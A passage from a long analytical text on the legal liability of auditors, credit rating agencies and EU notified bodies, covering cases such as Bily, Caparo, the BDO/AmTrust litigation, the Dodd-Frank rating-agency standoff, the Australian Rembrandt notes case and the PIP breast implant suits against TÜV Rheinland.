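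After New Jersey's accountants lobbied for a change, the state's legislature largely reversed the decision with *The Privity Law* (1995). The law normally requires that the client identified the claimant to the auditor in connection with a specific transaction, and that the auditor indicated to the claimant that it understood the claimant would rely on its work. A bank can instead use a written acknowledgement from the auditor. The state's supreme court has since read the statute strictly. According to Gibbons Law Alert, the court overturned a ruling that an auditor could be liable if it learned of the third party's reliance at any point during the audit.

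### Retreat in California and England

A lower California court had also adopted a foreseeable-user rule, but the California Supreme Court rejected it in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Osborne Computer had reported a profit of $69,000 for 1982, and its auditor, Arthur Young, gave the accounts a clean opinion. The company was bankrupt by September 1983. Investors sued, and their expert witness identified more than 40 faults in the audit and calculated that Osborne had really lost over $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about the company's weak controls, but his superiors did not do so.

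A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence, but the court reversed the award. The judges reasoned that the client writes the accounts and decides who sees them, yet after a bankruptcy the auditor is often the only party left that can pay damages. They also doubted that the audit had caused the investors' losses. The investors were insiders and venture capitalists putting money into a company whose sales had reached $10 million a month, and they might have invested even if they had known about a $3 million loss.

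The judges also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by contract. A lender can pay for its own audit, demand security, charge more interest or ask the auditor to address the report to it. This argument is persuasive for a bank making a large loan, but much less so for someone buying 200 shares. The New Jersey judges had quoted a leader of the accounting profession who said the independent audit spares everyone the cost of separate investigations. Much of that saving is lost if every reader has to commission another audit.

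California now lets only the client sue for negligence in the audit itself. Others can sue over a careless misstatement in the report if they belong to the limited group described in section 552. Massachusetts judges cited the California case and likewise refused to let every foreseeable reader sue, in a decision reprinted in *Economic Harm*.

In England, the House of Lords took a similar position in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, after a poor profit announcement had cut the share price from 143p to 63p, and then took over the company. It alleged that a reported profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000, and that the auditor, Touche Ross, should have foreseen a takeover by someone relying on the accounts. The judges assumed that the allegations were true and still ruled for the auditor. They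 held that Parliament required audits so that shareholders could supervise the company together at general meetings, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Caparo therefore could not recover its losses, even on shares it bought after becoming a shareholder.

Fidelity, as the client, could have sued the auditor over a careless audit, but it had little loss to claim because it did not lose money when Caparo paid too much for Fidelity's shares. Caparo, which bore the loss, had no contract with the auditor.

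### One bad loan under each rule

Suppose an auditor carelessly approves the accounts of an insolvent furniture maker. A bank reads the accounts, lends the company $1 million and gets nothing back. Whether the bank can recover its loss from the auditor depends largely on what the auditor knew before signing.

| Rule | Auditor knew of no particular loan | Auditor knew the audit was for a $1 million bank loan, but not which bank | Auditor knew which bank would lend and discussed the accounts with it |
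|---|---|---|---|
| New York, near-privity | No | No | Yes |
| Section 552, and California | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey, 1983 to 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey since 1995 | No | No | Yes, if the auditor knew of the loan when hired or agreed to it later |
| England | No | Uncertain | Yes |

"Yes" means the auditor owed the bank a duty, but the bank must still prove the other elements of negligence. The English entry is uncertain because the judges required a known recipient and a specific purpose, and an unnamed bank may not meet that test. Under section 552, the auditor could also escape liability if the company changed the transaction in a way that greatly increased the risk, such as using the accounts to sell a controlling stake in itself.

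The audit is equally bad in all three columns. An ordinary annual audit usually falls in the first column, so under most of these rules the auditor is not liable for negligence to the people most likely to read its opinion.

### Suing under federal securities law

Congress has given investors in public companies other ways to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if the documents registering new shares or bonds for public sale contain a serious misstatement, buyers can sue any accountant, engineer, appraiser or similar expert who agreed to be named as having certified the misstated part, though rating agencies were long exempt. The buyer need not prove negligence. The expert avoids liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true.

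Only people who bought the registered securities can sue under section 11, and their damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering. These limits address much of Cardozo's fear. An auditor asked to approve accounts for a $100 million share sale knows it could owe investors at most $100 million under section 11, and can set its fee accordingly. The furniture maker's bank cannot sue under section 11, because it made an ordinary loan and bought no registered securities.

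Most investors buy their shares from other investors, often years after the company first sold them. They usually sue under Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. The rule covers far more investors than section 11, but it makes auditors liable only for much worse conduct. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage sued its auditor after the brokerage's president defrauded them through an investment scheme. The president had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, and the customers argued that a careful auditor would have discovered this rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court held that carelessness was not enough. Lower courts accept recklessness as well as intent, but they define recklessness as an extreme failure, such as an audit so thin that it hardly counts as one. Since 1995, investors have also had to state facts pointing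 strongly to intent or recklessness at the start of the case, usually before they can obtain the auditor's working papers, which might contain such facts.

An auditor can also argue that it gave only an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a section 11 case, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact.

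A sincere opinion can also mislead by leaving something out. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful would mislead investors if it had never consulted a lawyer, because they would assume it had some such basis for the statement. Omnicare was not an auditor, but the reasoning fits audits well, because readers of an audit opinion assume that somebody did the audit, even though they know the opinion could be wrong.

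### AmTrust's investors and BDO

That assumption is central to a long case about AmTrust, an insurer that restated five years of accounts. Bloomberg Tax's *Value of Public Company Audits at Stake in BDO High Court Appeal* reports that the SEC suspended three auditors at BDO USA for their work on AmTrust's 2013 accounts. They completed key steps only after AmTrust filed the accounts, although BDO's opinion said the audit met PCAOB standards. Investors sued BDO under both section 11 and the law behind Rule 10b-5, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Certain Claims Against Audit Firm* (2023).

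The fraud claim depended on whether BDO's statement was "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. In August 2023 a panel of the federal appeals court in New York said it was not, because the wording was too general. This was awkward for the profession because it implied that investors ignore a sentence that appears in every audit report. In October 2024 the panel reversed itself and held that a false certification of this kind can be material (Cahill Gordon, 2025).

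BDO asked the Supreme Court to intervene. According to King & Spalding, it argued that the ruling could expose nearly half of all public-company audits to claims, even when their faults made no difference to investors. That figure is close to the PCAOB's 46% deficiency rate for 2023, which does not describe the average audit. Investors would still have to prove intent or recklessness, and few of those faults would show either. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Urged to Hear Case With Potential to Alter Materiality Standard* describes a narrower reading, in which the decision depended on unusually bad facts.

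The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BDO Denied Chance to Press Auditor Liability at High Court* (2025). Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* expects auditors to have more trouble getting such claims dismissed early, which matters because defendants often settle once they must hand over documents.

The investors have won permission to sue BDO as a class (Law360, *AmTrust Investors Get Class Cert. Over Flawed BDO Audits*). This lets them combine their claims but does not establish that BDO did anything wrong. A $19 million partial settlement in the wider litigation covers people whose shares came from AmTrust offerings in 2015 and 2016. The final approval hearing was set for 19 November 2026 (Levine 2026, *AmTrust $19M Securities Settlement*), almost 13 years after the end of the financial year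 that BDO's auditors had failed to finish checking on time.

### Lawsuits, reputation and the quality of audits

The New Jersey judges expected liability to make auditors more careful, and the California judges objected that nobody had shown them data to support this. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (2008), by Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg, later provided better evidence from companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Section 11 applies to the accounts in these companies' offering documents, but the accounts in their later annual reports normally expose the auditor only to the fraud rules, which are a weaker threat. The study could therefore compare audits of the same companies under strict and looser liability.

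They looked at accruals, the part of profit not yet received as cash, such as sales for which customers still have to pay. Managers can inflate accruals more easily than cash. Accruals were lower in the audited accounts before the share sale than afterwards, which suggests that auditors accepted fewer optimistic figures when section 11 applied. This is striking because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to exaggerate its profits. But underwriters, lawyers and SEC staff also examine the offering documents, and a company that has just raised money may have higher accruals without manipulating them. Audit fees were also higher when section 11 applied, though part of the extra fee may have paid the auditor for bearing risk instead of for doing more work.

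*Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), by Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan, examined a change in the other direction, a 1995 law that made it harder to sue auditors for securities fraud. After the law passed, auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure at companies that went bankrupt. The strong economy of the late 1990s may have made some failures harder to foresee, but the finding is consistent with the study of share offerings.

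Auditors have reasons to be careful even where lawsuits matter little. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Jieying Zhang, 2008) examines a scandal in Germany, where the law then limited an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company to €4 million. KPMG had approved the accounts of ComROAD, a German maker of vehicle-tracking systems that had invented nearly all its sales. Most were to a Hong Kong customer that, a journalist found, did not exist. The liability limit gave investors little reason to expect ruinous damages, but shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% around news of the scandal. The falls were larger at companies whose investors probably had more need of a trustworthy audit, and more clients than usual left KPMG that year.

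Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found a similar reaction in Japan in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012). ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had approved fraudulent accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after Japan's financial regulator suspended the firm for two months in 2006. Large and fast-growing companies were the most likely to leave. Because lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan, the departures are some evidence that clients care about an auditor's reputation apart from the chance to sue, but the suspension gave them other reasons to leave. They needed another auditor while ChuoAoyama could not work, and some may have feared another suspension.

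In both countries an auditor had something to lose besides damages, but that threat did not stop either firm from approving fraudulent accounts, and it took effect only after somebody else had exposed the fraud. The studies of those scandals measure how clients and investors punish an auditor afterwards, whereas the American studies come closer to measuring how auditors behave beforehand. The American studies give some support to the New Jersey judges' prediction, but not necessarily to a rule as broad as theirs, since section 11 achieves its effect while limiting who can sue and how much they can recover.

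### Defensive audits, scarce insurance and fewer firms

Liability can also fail to encourage care if courts cannot tell good audits from bad ones. Suppose a client has collapsed and investors claim $10 million. If a careful auditor has a 10% chance of losing the case and a careless one a 40% chance, care saves $3 million on average. Now suppose jurors judge with hindsight, which raises the chances to 35% and 45%. The auditor then has less reason to be careful, because care saves only $1 million, even though a careful auditor's expected damages have risen from $1 million to $3.5 million.

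An auditor in that position might fill its files with documents meant to impress a jury, or refuse new and risky companies. The California Supreme Court thought the second response likely, especially in young industries where many businesses fail. It relied on legal and economic commentary, so its prediction was no better supported by data than the one it rejected. Clear auditing standards reduce the problem, because an auditor can point to the steps it took. They help less where experts disagree about which steps matter.

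Insurance spreads the cost of claims, but insurers dislike risks that are rare, enormous and hard to price. The largest accounting firms cover much of their risk through insurance companies they own, so a very large loss still falls mainly on the partners. Smaller firms may give up public-company work if premiums rise faster than fees. A shortage of insurance is therefore a serious objection to unlimited liability, but a weaker one to liability for a known loan or share offering.

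The fear that lawsuits will leave too few audit firms has some basis. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 with many claims against it. But mergers alone reduced the Big Eight to the Big Five, and Andersen, the next to disappear, collapsed after a criminal prosecution. Restricting claims by people other than the client would not remove the danger, because clients could still sue. When a bank fails, a government receiver takes over its claims. In 2018 a judge ordered PricewaterhouseCoopers to pay $625 million to the receiver of Colonial Bank, an Alabama lender, for negligent audits, and the firm settled the following year for $335 million.

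Some countries address these fears by capping the damages an auditor can owe. A cap makes insurance easier to buy and helps keep audit firms in business, but a low one removes much of the reason to be careful. In the earlier example of a biology certificate, careful work paid only if the total penalty exceeded $7.5 million, even when half of all wrong certificates came to light. If damages were capped at $4 million, fines and the loss of reputation and licence would have to make up the remaining $3.5 million or more. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing, Germany raised its cap for auditors of listed companies to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. Britain lets a company and its auditor agree on a limit if shareholders approve, but a court can set aside a limit that is not fair and reasonable.

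Proportionate liability makes each wrongdoer pay only for the share of the loss that matches its blame. Suppose the furniture maker had raised its $1 million by selling bonds, and a court finds the managers 80% responsible and the auditor 20%. If the managers have no money, the traditional rule of joint liability lets investors collect the whole sum from the auditor. Under proportionate liability, the auditor pays $200,000 and the investors lose the other $800,000. That seems fairer to the auditor, but it puts the risk of the managers' bankruptcy on the investors, who had even less chance than the auditor of detecting the fraud.

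Congress chose a compromise in the 1995 law on securities lawsuits. An auditor that was reckless but did not knowingly break the law generally pays only its own share. If the other defendants cannot pay theirs, the auditor may have to pay up to 50% more, which would bring its bill in the example to $300,000. Investors of modest means who lose a large part of their wealth can still collect in full, and an auditor that knowingly took part in the fraud remains liable for everything. This protection does not cover auditors sued under section 11, who can still have to pay the whole loss.

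## Credit rating agencies: official status with little liability

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a grade from AAA, the safest, down to C or D. Grades of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and lower grades are "junk". Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch issue most ratings. Although American law gave ratings an effect that audit opinions never had, until 2010 a rating agency could help to sell bonds to the public without the section 11 liability that the auditor faced in the same sale.

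### How a grade became a licence

From the 1930s, American regulators barred banks from holding bonds that credit rating agencies considered speculative. The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the Senate that more than 70 years of such rules had made the three main agencies central to the bond market. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings in deciding how much capital stockbrokers needed, but counted only those from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a category that other regulators then adopted.

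Capital rules could make an AAA rating worth a lot of money to a bank. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed about $4 million of its own capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA securities backed by similar loans. The lower requirement applied whether or not the rating was right.

In a 1999 law-review article, Frank Partnoy called such grades "regulatory licenses". He argued that issuers (the companies and banks selling the debt) pay an agency mainly for access to buyers whom the law would otherwise keep away. That would explain how an agency could stay very profitable even if investors learned little from its grades. Bond prices do fall when an agency downgrades a company, and this may be because investors learn something from the new grade. But a downgrade to junk also forces some owners to sell, which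 could lower prices even if nobody learned anything.

Rating agencies needed little proof of accuracy to gain official recognition. The SEC said in 2003 that the most important factor in recognising an agency was whether the main users of ratings already considered it credible, which made it hard for newcomers to qualify. Congress replaced this informal process with registration in 2006, but forbade the SEC to regulate how agencies reached their ratings. Registered auditors face inspectors who can fault the work behind an opinion, whereas a recognised agency's ratings kept their legal weight even if they were prepared carelessly.

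The agencies once sold subscriptions to investors, but photocopiers made it easy to share the reports, and in the 1970s they began to charge issuers instead. By 2005 issuers supplied about 90% of their revenue, according to a passage from Partnoy quoted in Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*. An issuer could also approach several agencies and hire the one offering the highest rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers shopped around.

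### Free speech and Rule 436(g)

Investors who relied on an inaccurate rating had few ways to sue. The agencies argued that a rating was an opinion protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, much like a newspaper editorial. Where judges agreed, an investor had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) reports that this defence kept most lawsuits from reaching trial. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the defence to ratings shown only to a select group of investors, but the agencies settled that case before trial.

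Section 11 did not help investors either, because SEC Rule 436(g) let issuers print a recognised agency's rating in the offering documents without the consent that would have made the agency liable.

According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), the bank UBS wanted ratings in early 2007 for a mortgage investment called Vertical, but its banker would not cooperate with the analysts. One S&P analyst wrote to colleagues that such deals were unlikely to perform. S&P and Moody's still gave the top four parts of Vertical AAA ratings in April, and downgraded the investment six months later. A hedge fund that had bought some of Vertical sued, and its case continued against UBS but not against the agencies.

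### The mortgage ratings of 2006 and 2007

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Banks made these securities by pooling thousands of loans and dividing the right to the repayments into slices, with the lowest slice bearing losses first. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans and the top slice is worth $80 million. The top slice loses money only if losses on the pool exceed $20 million. If lenders recover half of what defaulting borrowers owe, more than 40% of the loans would have to default for that to happen. An agency could therefore reasonably give the top slice a much better grade than the loans themselves deserved, provided that its forecast of defaults was sound.

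Banks also pooled the lower slices of many deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies gave AAA ratings to the top slices of the CDOs too. This second round of pooling protects investors only if the original slices fail at different times, but a nationwide fall in house prices could wipe out similar slices in a hundred deals at once.

The agencies had little data on the riskier loans that had become common. In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that required 40% more protection against losses for BBB slices of new subprime deals, which were backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit. S&P did not retest the deals it had already rated. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of such deals and other complex products.

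Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss of less than 0.05%. By April 2010, Levin said, the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. Many owners of AAA slices eventually recovered most of their money despite the downgrades. But a rating that falls from AAA to junk within three or four years is of little use to anyone who bought because of it.

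Senate investigators concluded that the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps the immediate trigger of the financial crisis (Insurance Journal, 2011). The use of ratings in regulation probably made the shock worse, because many investors who had relied on the same ratings had to sell or raise more capital at the same time.

### Ford and the missing ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American response to the crisis, tried to make agencies liable in roughly the way auditors are. It made fraud claims easier to start by letting investors proceed if they alleged facts that strongly suggested the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The Act also repealed Rule 436(g), so issuers needed an agency's consent to print its rating, and an agency that consented exposed itself to liability under section 11.

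The agencies refused to consent, which created a deadlock for sellers of asset-backed securities, which are backed by pools of mortgages, car loans or other debts. If a sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the issuer to disclose the rating in the offering documents, but the issuer could no longer do so without the agency's permission. Ford's lending company pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans on 21 July, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

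The SEC gave way the next day. Its staff sent Ford a "no-action letter", promising not to recommend enforcement, which let issuers leave ratings out for six months. Cross (2010) announced the plan in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*. In November the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010) extended the promise "pending further notice". More than 11 years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other critics were still asking the SEC to reverse it, arguing that it defeated the clear intent of Congress.

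The staff argued reasonably that, without the letter, issuers could not have made registered sales, and that registration gives investors other protections. But the agencies had lost very little by refusing to consent. They could still rate the securities and charge for it, and investors could find the ratings elsewhere. By contrast, an audit firm that refuses to be named loses the work, because a company needs audited accounts to sell shares to the public.

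When liability depends on an attestor's consent, the attestor can therefore refuse, and the document loses the attestation instead of gaining a better one. Congress could have denied official recognition to any agency that withheld consent. But three agencies issue most ratings, so regulators would have found that threat almost as hard to carry out as a ban on one of the Big Four audit firms.

Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which would take away the official status those rules gave them. Removing them took years, and private investment policies could still require particular grades.

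### Did ratings improve after Dodd-Frank?

Dimitrov and colleagues looked for an effect of the new penalties on corporate bond ratings by comparing 18,606 rating announcements made between January 2006 and 21 July 2010 with 8,019 made from then until May 2012. They reasoned that investors may sue over a rating that was too high but have little reason to sue over one that was too low. An agency could respond to the penalties by taking more care or simply by giving everyone lower ratings.

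For companies with similar finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, which the researchers defined as a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65% around a downgrade after the Act, compared with 1.02% before it. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch did little business, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more valuable reputations to protect.

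This is weaker evidence against liability than it may seem. False warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% of all ratings, and the increase appears only after adjusting for companies' improving finances, so it depends on the study's model of what grade each company deserved. "False warning" is also a harsh name for many of these ratings, since most junk bonds do not default in any given year, although stricter definitions gave similar results. More importantly, no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study could not test whether agencies had become less likely to miss a default. It also left out mortgage securities, where the worst failures had occurred. And because the agencies had refused to be named, the study provides little evidence about what section 11 would have done.

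Later work is more favourable to the Act. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act*, found that companies' financial fundamentals explained their ratings better after it passed. Agencies may have been working more carefully, or they may have preferred figures that were easy to defend in court. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the border between investment grade and junk became less likely to seek a third rating, which suggests less shopping for a favourable one. However, Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. Some of these companies may have been sound borrowers that agencies marked down to protect themselves.

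### S&P's $1.375 billion settlement

Federal and state governments had more success against S&P than most private investors did. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle fraud and related claims by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage and CDO ratings. Half was a federal penalty and the rest went to the states and the District, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*. The settlement was less than a quarter of the three agencies' combined revenue for 2007.

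S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, as PBS noted, but it agreed to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes how S&P slowed the release of a new CDO model in 2005 after an investment bank warned that the model would cost S&P business. In February 2007 the staff who monitored old ratings wanted to issue public warnings about parts of roughly 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings for only 11. S&P went on rating CDOs full of subprime securities until July without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected.

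### The Australian councils

Investors in Australia won a negligence case over notes that S&P had rated AAA. From November 2006, 13 councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of these "Rembrandt" notes, which the bank ABN Amro had designed and a financial firm called LGFS sold. The notes were a bet, magnified up to 15 times, on the cost of insuring companies' debts against default. They were designed to keep the stake high after losses in the hope of winning the money back. The bet failed in October 2008, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money.

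The trial judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012) explains how S&P reached its AAA rating. To qualify, the notes had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of simulations, or 728 out of 100,000. ABN Amro told S&P that the insurance prices had a historical volatility of 15%, when the true figure was about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the true figure but used the bank's number. By the time it rated the councils' notes, S&P had decided that the assumption should be 25%, which would have ruled out AAA, but it treated the notes as a copy of an earlier deal and ran no new simulation.

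An appeal court upheld the finding of negligence in 2014. S&P did not know the councils' names, but it knew that investors in these particular notes would rely on its rating. Those investors could not check the rating themselves, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). S&P also knew the size of the issue, which addresses much of Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims. S&P was liable even though it called the rating an opinion, because a AAA grade implied that it had reasonable grounds for that opinion and had formed it carefully.

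S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each had to bear a third of the councils' losses. S&P owed investors a duty because it issued the rating for them to use, so it could not have avoided that duty by keeping its name out of a prospectus, as the agencies did in America. It could still have refused to rate such complicated notes or charged more for the risk.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) says the trial judgment was believed to be the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. But CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that investors would find it much harder to establish a duty of care if they could assess the risk themselves or had bought a simpler product.

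### Europe's right to sue

In 2013 the European Union gave investors a right to sue rating agencies, but only under strict conditions. Under the rule, reproduced in ESMA's *Article 35a Civil liability*, the agency must have broken a listed regulatory duty intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach must have affected the rating. The investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. This last condition is awkward for professional investors, because EU law separately bars them from relying solely or mechanically on ratings.

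The investor has to supply accurate and detailed information about the breach, although judges must take into account that the agency may hold the evidence. National law decides what counts as gross negligence. To win under Article 35a, the councils would have needed to prove more than that a competent agency would have calculated the volatility. They would have had to show that using ABN Amro's figure was grossly negligent and broke a listed duty. The article also allows other claims under national law, so they could have looked for an easier one there.

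## European notified bodies: from the PIP breast implants to the AI Act

EU law often requires an outside check before anyone may sell a product that can injure people. It usually leaves this check to a notified body, a private company that an EU state authorises to certify that products comply with EU law. A government authority assesses the company's staff, independence and procedures, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The company's certificates are then valid throughout the EU. The authority continues to supervise the company and can restrict or withdraw its status.

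The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it under contract. For many medical devices, the body certifies the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on its product and sell it across the EU, as Prescrire's *Dispositifs médicaux* (2023) explains. Manufacturers can look for a lenient body because they may use any suitable one in any member state. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented an artificial hip that shared the faults of a recalled model and found a Slovak body prepared to approve it.

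### How PIP deceived its auditors

Jean-Claude Mas founded the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1991. It became the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants and exported more than 80% of them, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013). Its notified body was part of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the implants' design and certified it in March 2004. TÜV Rheinland stresses in its statement *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it never tested the implants themselves, which the law did not require.

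The approved design used a medical silicone gel made by the American company Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. According to Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP could switch production back to the approved gel and hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a violation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

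PIP staff deleted records of industrial silicone purchases from the company's database but did not invent purchases of Nusil gel to replace them. The records therefore showed no purchases of Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified type. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), later gave this gap great weight.

Surgeons began to report an unusual number of ruptures, and inspectors from the French medicines agency visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. They found the unapproved gel, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. It had sold nearly a million faulty implants. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) repeats a common early estimate that 300,000 women in 65 countries had received them. Later reports put the number of victims at 400,000.

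The medical harm is harder to measure. More than half of the 30,000 affected women in France had their implants removed, and French health authorities recorded problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation in 7,500 cases. But a scientific panel working for the European Commission concluded in 2014 that the implants could not be linked to toxicity and that women did not need to have them removed as a precaution (AFP, *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body*, 2017). Many women had already had surgery on earlier official advice.

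Mas received a four-year prison sentence and a €75,000 fine for fraud, including fraud against TÜV. His company had no money for the victims. Its liability insurer covered only women in France, and the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law allowed this limit, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*. For most victims outside France, TÜV was the obvious party left to sue.

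### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German judges asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take every step necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. It left the conditions for claiming damages to national law, provided that such claims were not treated worse than similar domestic ones or made practically impossible.

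The ruling leaves a gap, because a body that need not read the purchasing records may never see the evidence that would oblige it to read them. Four months after the ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected Schmitt's claim (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). It was bound by the lower court's finding that there had been no breach of duty.

### Why German patients lost and French courts awarded damages

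The Bundesgerichtshof returned to the question in 2020, when a health insurer sought €50,287 for operations on 26 women. The judges ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP. PIP had signed the contract to gain access to the market, and the patients had not known that TÜV was involved, let alone relied on its work.

The judges nevertheless held that patients could sue under a rule that makes people liable for culpably breaking a law designed to protect others. A physically injured patient does not have to show that she read the certificate, whereas lenders and investors in the auditing cases usually had to show that they relied on the accounts. Cardozo had treated careless words differently from dangerous objects, and a certificate for an implant involves both.

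The judges also reasoned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body would risk a claim for being too strict but none for being too lenient, so patients needed a right to sue to correct that imbalance. They added that a government agency doing the same work could be liable for its failures, so it would be odd to exempt a private firm that had taken the agency's place.

This settled only whether a duty could exist, and the case went back to a lower court to examine what TÜV had done. TÜV says German courts have dismissed PIP claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023. It also cites dismissals in Belgium, Italy and Spain. Its list of supporting decisions includes the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 judgment but omits the 2020 one. The dismissals suggest that a right to sue is of limited use if courts then find that the attestor took enough care.

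In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, which could have forced about 1,700 women to return the money. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018), and the case went to Paris for a new hearing.

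In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld findings that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV had argued that nothing it knew at the time pointed to fraud. It put the rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 at around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers. Comparing gel purchases with output would have meant separating Nusil's gel from PIP's many other materials and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said nobody would do this without reason for suspicion.

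The judges answered that the auditors had already checked the records that gave reason for suspicion. TÜV's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009, and they told criminal investigators that checking supplies was one of the first steps in an audit. A year's production with no purchases of the main ingredient is much easier to notice than a shortfall of 10% or 15%, which would have made TÜV's point about complexity persuasive. On causation, the French courts reasoned that a surprise visit would have exposed the industrial gel, because PIP's staff hid it only when they heard that auditors were coming.

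The Cour de cassation still sent much of the case to an appeal court in Lyon. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the gap in November 2004. The date matters to the women because even a perfect audit in late 2004 could not have protected someone who had received her implants in 2003. The Cour de cassation also rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006.

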